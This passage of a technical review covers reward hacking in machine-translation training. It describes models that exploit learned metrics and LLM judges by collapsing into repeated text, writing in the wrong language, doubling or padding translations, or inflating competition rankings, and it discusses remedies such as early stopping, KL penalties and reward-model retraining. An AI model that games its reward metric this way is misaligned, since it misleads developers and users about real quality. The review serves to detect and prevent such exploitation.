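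2. For each language pair, they trained a random forest to predict the COMET score from the other four. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 1,000 small ones.
3. They scored every competing system's translations with the four other metrics and put the forest's prediction in place of the COMET score.
4. They averaged the predictions to rank the systems.

Suppose ordinary translations with a chrF score of 50 and a COMETKiwi score of 80 usually get about 84 from COMET. If a translation chosen with COMET has the same two scores but gets 88 from COMET, MintAdjust replaces the 88 with something near 84. The method needs no human ratings, but its weakness is that interference also inflates COMETKiwi and the other learned metrics. Pombal and colleagues hope that these smaller biases dilute each other.

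They tested it on pairs of systems that included the MBR version of Tower, using soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair, let p be the p-value for the hypothesis that one system is better than the other, calculated once from human ratings and once from the metric. The pair then scores

1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

If the human ratings give 0.02 and the metric gives 0.30, the pair scores 0.72. A metric therefore loses accuracy when it ranks the pair in the wrong order, and also when its result is much more or less certain than the raters' result. The right-hand column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

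| Method | All pairs with Tower | Strongest systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MintAdjust ranks first, but its leads over uncorrected COMET (0.0001 for all pairs and 0.007 for the strongest systems) are too small to show that the correction works. MintAdjust was best or joint best in 5 of the 11 language pairs, but in English–Ukrainian it scored 0.715, compared with 0.827 for COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.

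Accuracy rose to 0.866 when the forest learned from all the other systems' translations and used only reference-based metrics. Averaging those metrics' rescaled scores for each translation gave 0.846, so the choice of metrics explains much of the gain. The researchers compared these setups on the test data, which probably overstates the best one's accuracy.

The more useful result may be that MetricX, xCOMET and COMETKiwi were no better than COMET at ranking Tower against its competitors, even though COMET had been used to select Tower's outputs.

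### Automatic and human rankings at WMT 2025

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer case from the following year's competition. The organisers collected translations from 60 systems, too many to rate by hand, so they used an automatic ranking, AutoRank, to choose about 18 of them per language pair for human evaluation. For most languages, AutoRank combined MetricX, xCOMET, COMETKiwi and the judgements of two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A.

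Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first on AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs that human raters evaluated, but the raters put it in the top group in only three. The table gives its human rank in ten pairs, along with its score and that of the best machine translation, both out of 100. A range of ranks means the system was statistically tied with others. The rankings include the human reference translation.

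| Direction | Human rank | Human score | Best machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English to Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English to Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English to Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| English to Ukrainian | 4–5 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| Czech to German | 4–7 | 87.2 | 90.7 |
| English to Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
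| English to Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The drop was usually one to five places, but it was larger for Japanese. The raters' winner was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs.

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may come from how Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained. Its developers used GRPO, with a larger version of xCOMET and a language model judge as the reward. AutoRank also included xCOMET and the same kind of judge, prompted in the same way. The organisers had included the judges partly to reduce bias towards systems that rerank their outputs, but they note that some participants then trained their systems on these judges. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* had warned that automatic scores might be biased, and the organisers list this bias among their main findings.

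The Arabic result has a different explanation. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic when the task asked for Egyptian Arabic, and the raters gave them very low scores. Metrics that aren't given the target language can't penalise this, whether or not systems were trained to optimise them.

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best of the smaller open models in ten language pairs, so training on metrics may well have improved it, though by less than AutoRank indicated. Using metrics does not always inflate a system's rank. Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter system, used both MBR decoding and quality estimation. The English–Chinese raters ranked it first, although AutoRank had placed several systems above it.

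Teams still select outputs this way. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes an entry that samples candidates in sequence and reranks them by round-robin voting. It reports a much higher correlation with human judgements than standard methods achieve, though the team was assessing its own method.

### Telling collapse, interference and improvement apart

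This invented table shows one system before optimisation and three possible results afterwards.

| Measure | Before | Collapse | Interference | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric used for optimisation | 75 | 86 | 80 | 79 |
| Closely related metric | 78 | 30 | 81 | 82 |
| Metric with a different encoder and data | 70 | 15 | 70 | 73 |
| chrF | 55 | 12 | 51 | 56 |
| Different outputs for 1,000 sources | 995 | 90 | 995 | 996 |
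| Output length divided by reference length | 1.02 | 1.70 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Human rating | 72 | 2 | 71 | 77 |

The collapsed system has the best score on the metric used for optimisation, but the collapse shows in every other row. Interference is much harder to spot because its first two rows, counts of different outputs and lengths all look like those of the real improvement. Only the less closely related metric, chrF and the human rating distinguish the two.

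Counting repeated outputs is easy and would have caught the hotel review, as would measuring the entropy of the output. Counting only exact matches misses outputs with small variations, such as the capital P in "HotelPersonal", and otherwise correct translations with a universal suffix attached. Counting long word sequences that recur in translations of unrelated sources catches both.

Language identification catches output in the wrong language, which learned metrics often overrate, but it also raises false alarms. Kocmi and colleagues flagged a system whenever fastText detected the wrong language in more than 10% of its outputs. This flagged 13 systems for Serbian in Latin script, mostly because fastText misidentified Serbian as Croatian or Bosnian. It identified the same text correctly once they converted it to Cyrillic. The Marathi warnings were more serious, since some of those outputs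 really were partly or mainly in Hindi. Someone who reads the language therefore has to check the flagged outputs.

Copied source text needs a separate check, which can simply measure how many word sequences the output shares with the source. Not every QE metric rewards copying. In the organisers' test, COMETKiwi-XL scored copied sources at 0.23 on average and reference translations at 0.55. MetricX behaved quite differently in Liu and colleagues' training runs, so developers should test the metric they use.

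The length ratio reveals added explanations, omissions and translations given twice. Evaluators should check it sentence by sentence, because long and short outputs can cancel out in the average. The ratio cannot detect invented content of normal length or a wrong year.

A second learned metric is more useful if it has a different encoder and was trained on different data, but the data is hard to vary because most learned metrics use the ratings from WMT. Prompted language models can offer some independence until developers start training systems on their scores. Pombal and colleagues suggest that competition organisers could reserve some metrics for evaluation, but warn that the separation is rarely clean. Disagreement on a single passage means little because it is common. At WMT 2025, Kocmi and colleagues divided the scores for each paragraph into ten bands, and in 24% of cases two metrics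 put the same translation at least six bands apart. A developer should instead look for a change in how the metrics relate to each other after optimisation.

Word matching can't share a learned metric's quirks because it contains no trained network. It was the worst measure overall in the MintAdjust test, but in 4 of the 11 language pairs, including English–Japanese, chrF agreed with the raters better than any other method. A fall in chrF or BLEU is a reason to read the translations, but it doesn't prove that they got worse. Freitag and colleagues' BLEURT-selected translations lost almost 9 BLEU points, yet professional translators found fewer errors in them.

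Even when all these metrics agree, they may share a flaw, such as giving too little weight to wrong years. Something similar happened with Egyptian Arabic at WMT 2025. AutoRank averaged five scorers, two of which were given the name of the target language, but human raters gave its top-ranked system only 3.2 out of 100.

Human raters should therefore compare a sample of translations from before and after optimisation, without knowing which is which. For English–Japanese at WMT 2025, each system received 378 ratings at about 89 seconds each, a little over nine hours in total. A small sample can miss rare errors: if a fault affects 1% of outputs, there is a 37% chance that 100 randomly chosen translations will not include it. It helps to add sentences with numbers and names, very long sources, and passages on which the metrics disagree most.

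Human ratings are noisy. Kocmi and colleagues report that the correlation between annotators was only 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.28 for English–Japanese. In Serbian, some annotators marked every word as an error because the text was in Latin script, and others overlooked words that don't exist. Having two people rate each translation makes such problems easier to find.

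## Limiting the optimiser and repairing the metric

Repetition counts and human ratings can reveal over-optimisation. To prevent it, developers can limit the optimiser by stopping it early or by penalising outputs that the original system would rarely produce. They can also correct the metric's mistakes before or during training.

### Stopping early

The simplest limit is to choose from fewer candidates or train for fewer steps. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) works out where to stop when a program picks the highest-scoring of n samples. Rank all the texts a model might produce by their scores, and let u be a text's position in this ranking, from 0 to 1. If q(u) is the average true quality at that position, the expected quality of the chosen text is

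∫ q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the condition for the best n, which the paper calls the hacking threshold:

∫ q(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

In an invented example, a translation's quality is q(u) = 2u − u²⁰, where u is the percentile of its metric score, written as a fraction. Quality rises with the score up to about the 89th percentile, then falls by 40% between there and the top. The expected quality is 0.95 for a single sample, 1.49 for the highest-scoring of 8, 1.15 for the highest-scoring of 100 and 1.02 for the highest-scoring of 1,000. Sampling more than about 8 translations therefore lowers the expected quality of the one selected.

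However, the formula requires the true quality, which for translation means human ratings. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) proposes a stopping rule that uses only the reward scores. The rule is meant for problems with right and wrong answers, where the scores form two separate groups, and the paper leaves other cases to further work. Translation quality varies by degree, so the rule may not work for translation.

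Stopping early can preserve most of the possible gain in quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if true quality is normally distributed, even a perfect selector gains at most √(2 log N) standard deviations from N samples. Stopping at 100 samples instead of 10,000 therefore gives up only about a third of the possible gain. With an imperfect scorer, quality can stop improving much sooner. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which quality fell beyond 16 samples when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which real annotators disagree.

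Light training may exploit a metric less than heavy selection does, though the evidence here comes only from automatic metrics. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compares reranking with reinforcement learning on an English–French system, optimising for an early QE version of COMET. Reranking 100 candidates raised that metric from 13.5 to 39.1, but BLEU fell from 35.6 to 30.0 and BLEURT from 68.1 to 66.2. Reinforcement learning raised the metric only to 17.7, while BLEU rose to 36.3 and BLEURT stayed at 68.1. The training used carefully filtered data and an algorithm that limits the size of each update.

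He et al. found that some errors multiply only near the end of a training run, so a developer who wants to stop in time has to keep monitoring a signal other than the reward.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot block

Developers can also let training continue but charge the model for moving away from its starting point. In the form that Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, give, training maximises

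E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ the original model, R the reward and β the weight of the penalty. With β = 0 nothing but the reward counts. A very large β keeps the model almost unchanged, so it gains little from the metric even where the metric is right. In between, a change pays off only if it raises the average reward by more than β times the divergence it requires.

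This explains why a weight of 0.01 did not prevent the wrong-language output that Liu and colleagues saw when they trained on MetricX alone. The share of such output rose from 7.67% to 92.43%, which requires a divergence of at least 2.1 nats per sentence, or a penalty of 0.02 at this weight. Even if the real divergence was ten times as large, the penalty was only 0.2, whereas GRPO rescales the rewards in each group to a standard deviation of 1. The penalty was too small to matter because the model already produced wrong-language output fairly often.

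A KL penalty might have blocked the hotel review more easily. Suppose the review scored 0.12 higher on BLEURT than a normal translation, and training used the raw scores. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty outweighs that gain once the divergence exceeds 12 nats, meaning the original system gave the review a probability below about 1 in 160,000. It probably did for most news sentences. Neither of Yan and colleagues' two repairs included a KL penalty, so they did not test this calculation.

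The same KL penalty would also have blocked good translations, because it depends only on a translation's probability, not its quality. The translations that Freitag and colleagues selected with BLEURT v0.2 scored 0.074 higher than beam search output, and experts found fewer errors in them. But they were also less probable by 12.9 nats (assuming natural logarithms), so a system that always produced them would incur an extra penalty of 0.13, more than the 0.074 it gained.

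Outside translation, a KL penalty has worked against crude exploits. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics, with a small language model grading its answers from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the grades rose sharply while accuracy on the test set peaked early, and the model filled its answers with brackets and HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented most of this. Gradient regularisation, which penalises steep changes in the training objective, did too, and it led to better final accuracy than the KL penalty.

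The gradient also grew when the exploitation began, so its size could serve as a warning. But the paper cautions that for some reward functions this warning could be misleading and the regularisation could cause exploitation. A full collapse in translation is probably one such case, because once every candidate is the same hotel review, the rewards are nearly equal and the gradient is close to zero.

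*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) reports that rewards within a group became almost identical late in training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of these rewards, which would magnify meaningless differences, so the paper adds 0.0001 to the divisor. This reduces the magnification very little. In a group of eight, a candidate that scores 0.01 above the others still gets an advantage of 2.57, compared with 2.65 without the correction.

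### Penalising outliers among the samples

A KL penalty is awkward when a program only selects among samples. Jinnai and colleagues found that it mostly did no better than plain best-of-N selection. KL estimates from a small sample are very unstable. For one question about Broadway actors, the values for 128 sampled answers ranged from 627 to 5,870. KL also treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as entirely different outputs.

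Jinnai and colleagues instead reward a candidate for resembling the other samples. They choose the candidate y with the highest

R(x, y) + β (1/N) Σ U(y, y′)

where U measures the similarity of two texts and the sum runs over the N samples. The second term is the quantity that MBR decoding maximises, so β = 0 gives ordinary best-of-N selection and a very large β gives MBR decoding. They prove that maximising this term is the same as minimising the Wasserstein distance between the chosen text and the samples. This distance is the cost of turning one distribution into another, when moving probability between similar texts is cheap.

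Suppose a strange text scores 0.86 and has an average similarity of 0.2 to the other samples, while a good translation scores 0.74 and has an average similarity of 0.8. The good translation ranks higher if β, the weight on similarity, is above 0.2. But the method works only if the similarity measure U doesn't share the metric's flaw. If U is BLEURT, it could rate the hotel review as similar to every other sample. Jinnai and colleagues instead used the similarity of sentence vectors from a separate network. The method also does little to exclude a translation with a wrong year, because such a translation closely resembles the correct ones.

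They tested the combined rule on general instructions, with 128 samples for each prompt. The reward models were weak, with rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with the stronger reward model that stood in for human judgement. In most settings the combined rule beat both best-of-N selection and MBR decoding. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the reward model and dataset, so it has to be tuned, though about ten examples were enough. They did no human evaluation, and for translation they checked only that the second term favours candidates near the centre of the samples.

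*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee. It modifies best-of-N selection to avoid texts that are improbable under the original model, and proves that performance then never falls as N grows, which would remove the need to find the right N at which to stop. The method is based on the idea that improbable outputs are more likely to exploit the reward. This fits the hotel review better than it fits common errors such as the wrong language.

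### Training the metric on known failures

Limiting the optimiser leaves the metric's mistakes in place. Training the metric on examples of what it overrates is a more direct repair, and Juraska and colleagues did this with MetricX-24. They altered rated translations from 49 language pairs to make bad ones and assigned each a score on an error scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). Empty strings, random words and fluent but unrelated sentences all got 25. Translations with part of the text missing got between 5 and 25, and those without their final punctuation got 1. They also included copies of the reference, which got 0.

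Synthetic examples made up a small share of the training data. The first of two training stages used one example of each kind for every 100 human ratings, and the second used one for every 5,000. These examples account for the metric's large gains on empty strings and unrelated sentences. Agreement with human raters barely changed, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the gains. For individual passages, agreement rose from 61.2% to 61.8% in English–German and fell from 54.6% to 54.4% in Chinese–English.

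Juraska and colleagues also improved MetricX by adding human ratings from a wider range of languages to the second stage. Without any synthetic examples, it ranked 92% of unrelated sentences and 82% of incomplete translations correctly, up from 81% and 69%. Neither the added ratings nor the synthetic examples did much to improve its ranking of translations with missing punctuation. The researchers suspect that some of their references were imperfect, so the synthetic scores trained the metric incorrectly.

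Liu and colleagues used MetricX-24, the repaired metric, and it was still exploitable. None of the synthetic categories covers text in the wrong language or copies of the source. Even the random words and unrelated sentences were in the correct language, so the synthetic examples could not train MetricX to detect the wrong one.

Doubled translations are a more worrying case because Juraska and colleagues had tested for them. They made synthetic examples but left them out of training because the metric already seemed to detect them. The final version, when given a reference, ranked 99.4% of doubled translations correctly. Yet Liu and colleagues' small model learned to exploit the version without references by translating everything twice. In one case it put a label between the copies, which the simple test examples didn't have. High accuracy on a fixed set of bad translations doesn't show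 how the metric will score the variations a model can produce during training.

*Remedy-R* (2025) found similar gaps in xCOMET, which also trained on synthetic failures. xCOMET gave empty translations 73.8 out of 100 and untranslated copies of the source 82.0. The paper's own metric, a language model that reasons before it scores, reportedly handled such cases better without any synthetic examples.

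### RIVAL: retraining the reward model as the translator changes

A developer can't list every failure in advance, but the system produces examples of the ones it finds during training. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used these examples to keep retraining the reward model. They were training a system at Bilibili, a Chinese video company, to translate casual subtitles into English.

In their pilot experiment, they collected two translations of each group of ten subtitle lines, a strong one from GPT-4o and a weak one from Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, the model they wanted to improve. They then trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model to score the strong translation higher, which it did for 99.5% of pairs, and used its scores to train Qwen2.5-7B-Chat with GRPO.

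The reward kept rising and the lengths of the translations looked normal, but the small model did worse than one trained in the ordinary way on GPT-4o's translations. It had started adding content that was not in the source, and the reward model scored the results highly. When GPT-4o judged the outputs, the gap between the small model and the strong translations first narrowed and then widened. Li and colleagues say this happened because the reward model had learned to recognise the small model's original mistakes, and the later ones were different.

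Their remedy alternates between the two models:

1. The current translator translates the sources again.
2. The program discards pairs in which the new translation is very similar to the strong one.
3. The reward model trains to score the strong translation above the new one, with some translations from earlier rounds mixed in.
4. The translator trains with GRPO on the updated reward model, and the next round begins.

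As an objective, with r the reward model and π the translator, this is

min over r, max over π:  E[r(π's translation)] − E[r(strong translation)]

The objective as written also includes a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, but Li and colleagues set its weight to 0. The protection therefore had to come from the retraining.

Ranking alone proved unstable over several rounds, so they added a second output to the reward model, trained to predict each translation's BLEU score with the strong translation as the reference. They added its loss to the ranking loss. Once trained, the reward model needs no reference. Mean absolute error worked better than squared error for the BLEU prediction, lowering the prediction error from 0.93 to 0.19.

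The table combines the two main experiments. The subtitle runs used only the ranking signal, while the WMT runs used both signals. German was not part of the training.

| Model | Subtitles: accuracy out of 4, judged by GPT-4o | Subtitles: COMETKiwi | English–Chinese: BLEU | English–Chinese: COMETKiwi | English–German: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 2.52 | 64.03 | 31.50 | 65.41 | 27.23 |
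| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.97 | 65.89 | 38.77 | 71.39 | 22.16 |
| RIVAL, first round | 2.69 | 65.22 | 34.76 | 69.12 | 26.44 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.28 | 66.27 | 38.62 | 69.72 | 25.70 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.06 | 66.49 | 39.39 | 72.60 | 25.25 |

Retraining the reward model clearly helped between the first and second rounds. In the third round of the subtitle experiment, GPT-4o's accuracy score fell while COMETKiwi rose slightly, so a developer relying on COMETKiwi would have continued training. With the BLEU signal, the WMT scores improved in every round, but the two experiments used different data, so they don't isolate the effect of the signal. German also got slightly worse each round, though less than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

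Li and colleagues have decent evidence that translation improved overall, but weaker evidence that the model stopped adding content, which was the original problem. GPT-4o, which scored the translations, was instructed not to deduct accuracy points for logical additions, so a plausible invention might not have lowered the score. GPT-4o also wrote the strong translations used as references. Three volunteers gave subtitle translations ratings close to GPT-4o's, but they presumably used the same criteria.

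### Rewards for individual words

xCOMET marks errors and their severity, so it can show which words to change, unlike a single score for the whole translation. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) used these marks as rewards. Each correct word earned 8 points, and words in minor, major and critical errors earned 4, 2 and 1. The training program then used PPO, an algorithm that limits the size of each update, to adjust each word's probability separately.

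With the usual MQM penalties (0 for a correct word, then −1, −5 and −25), COMET-22 on English–French was 86.0, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. With the new points it was 87.2. Ramos and colleagues attribute the improvement to the smoother steps between levels. If the program simply added up the MQM penalties, an empty translation would get a perfect 0, whereas under the new points even a wrong word adds to the total. Ramos and colleagues say that PPO's limit on updates helps to keep longer translations from gaining too much, but padding is still worth checking for.

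They compared word-level and sentence-level rewards from xCOMET on three models. These are the English–German results for NLLB on the WMT 2018 test set. Two professional translators also gave 200 examples scores out of 100.

| Training | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET-22 | COMETKiwi-23 | First translator | Second translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.07 | 76.35 | 87.18 | 72.57 | 64.5 | 54.2 |
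| Sentence-level reward | 43.09 | 76.72 | 87.18 | 72.84 | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Word-level reward | 42.63 | 77.60 | 88.27 | 75.16 | 66.9 | 56.1 |

The word-level reward scored higher than the sentence-level reward on all three learned metrics, including BLEURT, which is less closely related to xCOMET than the other two. But one translator rated the two methods equal, and the other preferred the sentence-level reward. Both preferred reinforcement learning to ordinary fine-tuning, so the reward was useful, but the word-level reward's extra gain on the metrics looks like the interference that Pombal and colleagues described.

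The evidence is better for longer texts. On WMT 2024, with the Tower model, human ratings averaged 82.6 for the word-level reward, 2.3 points above the sentence-level one, and the advantage was larger for long sources. BLEU and chrF also rose. On English–French, however, chrF fell from 67.6 after ordinary fine-tuning to 60.1 with word-level rewards, while BLEU rose by a point. Ramos and colleagues suggest that optimising tokens reduced character-level accuracy somewhat. That may not account for a 7.5-point drop, and someone should read the translations to check.

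Word-level rewards make training more precise, but they don't correct xCOMET's errors. If xCOMET misses a wrong name, every word in that name still gets the full reward.

### Language models as judges

More recent systems replace the metric with a language model that grades translations according to written instructions. A developer can change the instructions when a new problem appears, without collecting more ratings. *Translate-R1* (2026), for example, has a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model compare each translation with a reference, and sets the reward to

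(accuracy + completeness) / 4

For summaries, the same system first gives a score of 0 if more than half of the sentences are copied. If the output is more than twice as long as the reference, the system also multiplies the reward by exp(−0.5(r − 2)), where r is the output's length divided by the reference's. A summary four times as long as the reference thus keeps 37% of its reward. The translation formula has no length factor, so additions lower the reward only if the judge's score penalises them.

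Judges of this kind can fail badly. *GRRM* (2026) trained translation models on several rewards, including PQM-GenRM, a reward model that writes out its assessment. With this reward, performance on translation out of English fell to 7.13. The paper's successful models scored between 79 and 87 on individual language pairs when another language model judged them. The failure occurred both with models that reason before translating and with models that don't, so the paper attributes it to the reward model. The paper's own reward, which scores a group of candidates relative to each other, did better than BLEURT and the other rewards on most tests.

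Adding a judge to a metric doesn't guarantee safety either, as Shy-hunyuan-MT's inflated automatic ranking at WMT 2025 suggests.

Training on several rewards requires care in how they are combined. In an English–Chinese experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained a Llama model on BLEURT and a second score called TRank. With ordinary GRPO, 68.7% of the outputs were not in Chinese. Giving each reward equal influence lowered this to 5.6%. A heavy penalty for any output that a language-identification program didn't recognise as Chinese lowered it further, to 1.2% with ordinary GRPO and 0.6% with the balanced version. Once the penalty was in place, balancing the rewards made little difference to quality. A direct check like this works well when the developer knows what the failure is and a program can detect it.

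### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | quality that falls after an initial rise | metric curves in translation; theory for selection | when to stop without human ratings; errors that appear suddenly |
| KL penalty | drift towards very improbable text | success in mathematics with a judge; failure at weight 0.01 in translation | errors the model already makes; good but unusual translations |
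| Regularised best-of-N | outliers with high scores | Jinnai and colleagues, on general instructions with a stronger reward model as judge | errors common to many samples; effect on translation quality |
| Ordinary loss or a second metric in the reward | collapse into repeated text | metric scores from Yan and colleagues | flaws that the metrics share |
| Language and word-alignment checks | wrong language, additions, omissions | metrics and native speakers' preferences | mixed languages; faults that no check covers |
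| Combined metrics in MBR decoding | bias towards one metric | professional-style human ratings in six language pairs | shared errors; computing cost |
| Synthetic failures in metric training | known kinds of bad translation | Juraska and colleagues, on altered translations | new kinds, and variants of the known ones |
| Retraining the reward model | exploits that appear during training | Li and colleagues, with GPT-4o and metrics | plausible additions; decline in other languages |
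| Word-level rewards | one vague score for a long text | Ramos and colleagues, with mixed human results | errors that xCOMET doesn't mark |
| Language-model judges | faults that written instructions can describe | automatic scores, with one severe failure in *GRRM* | the judge's own weaknesses; independent evaluation |
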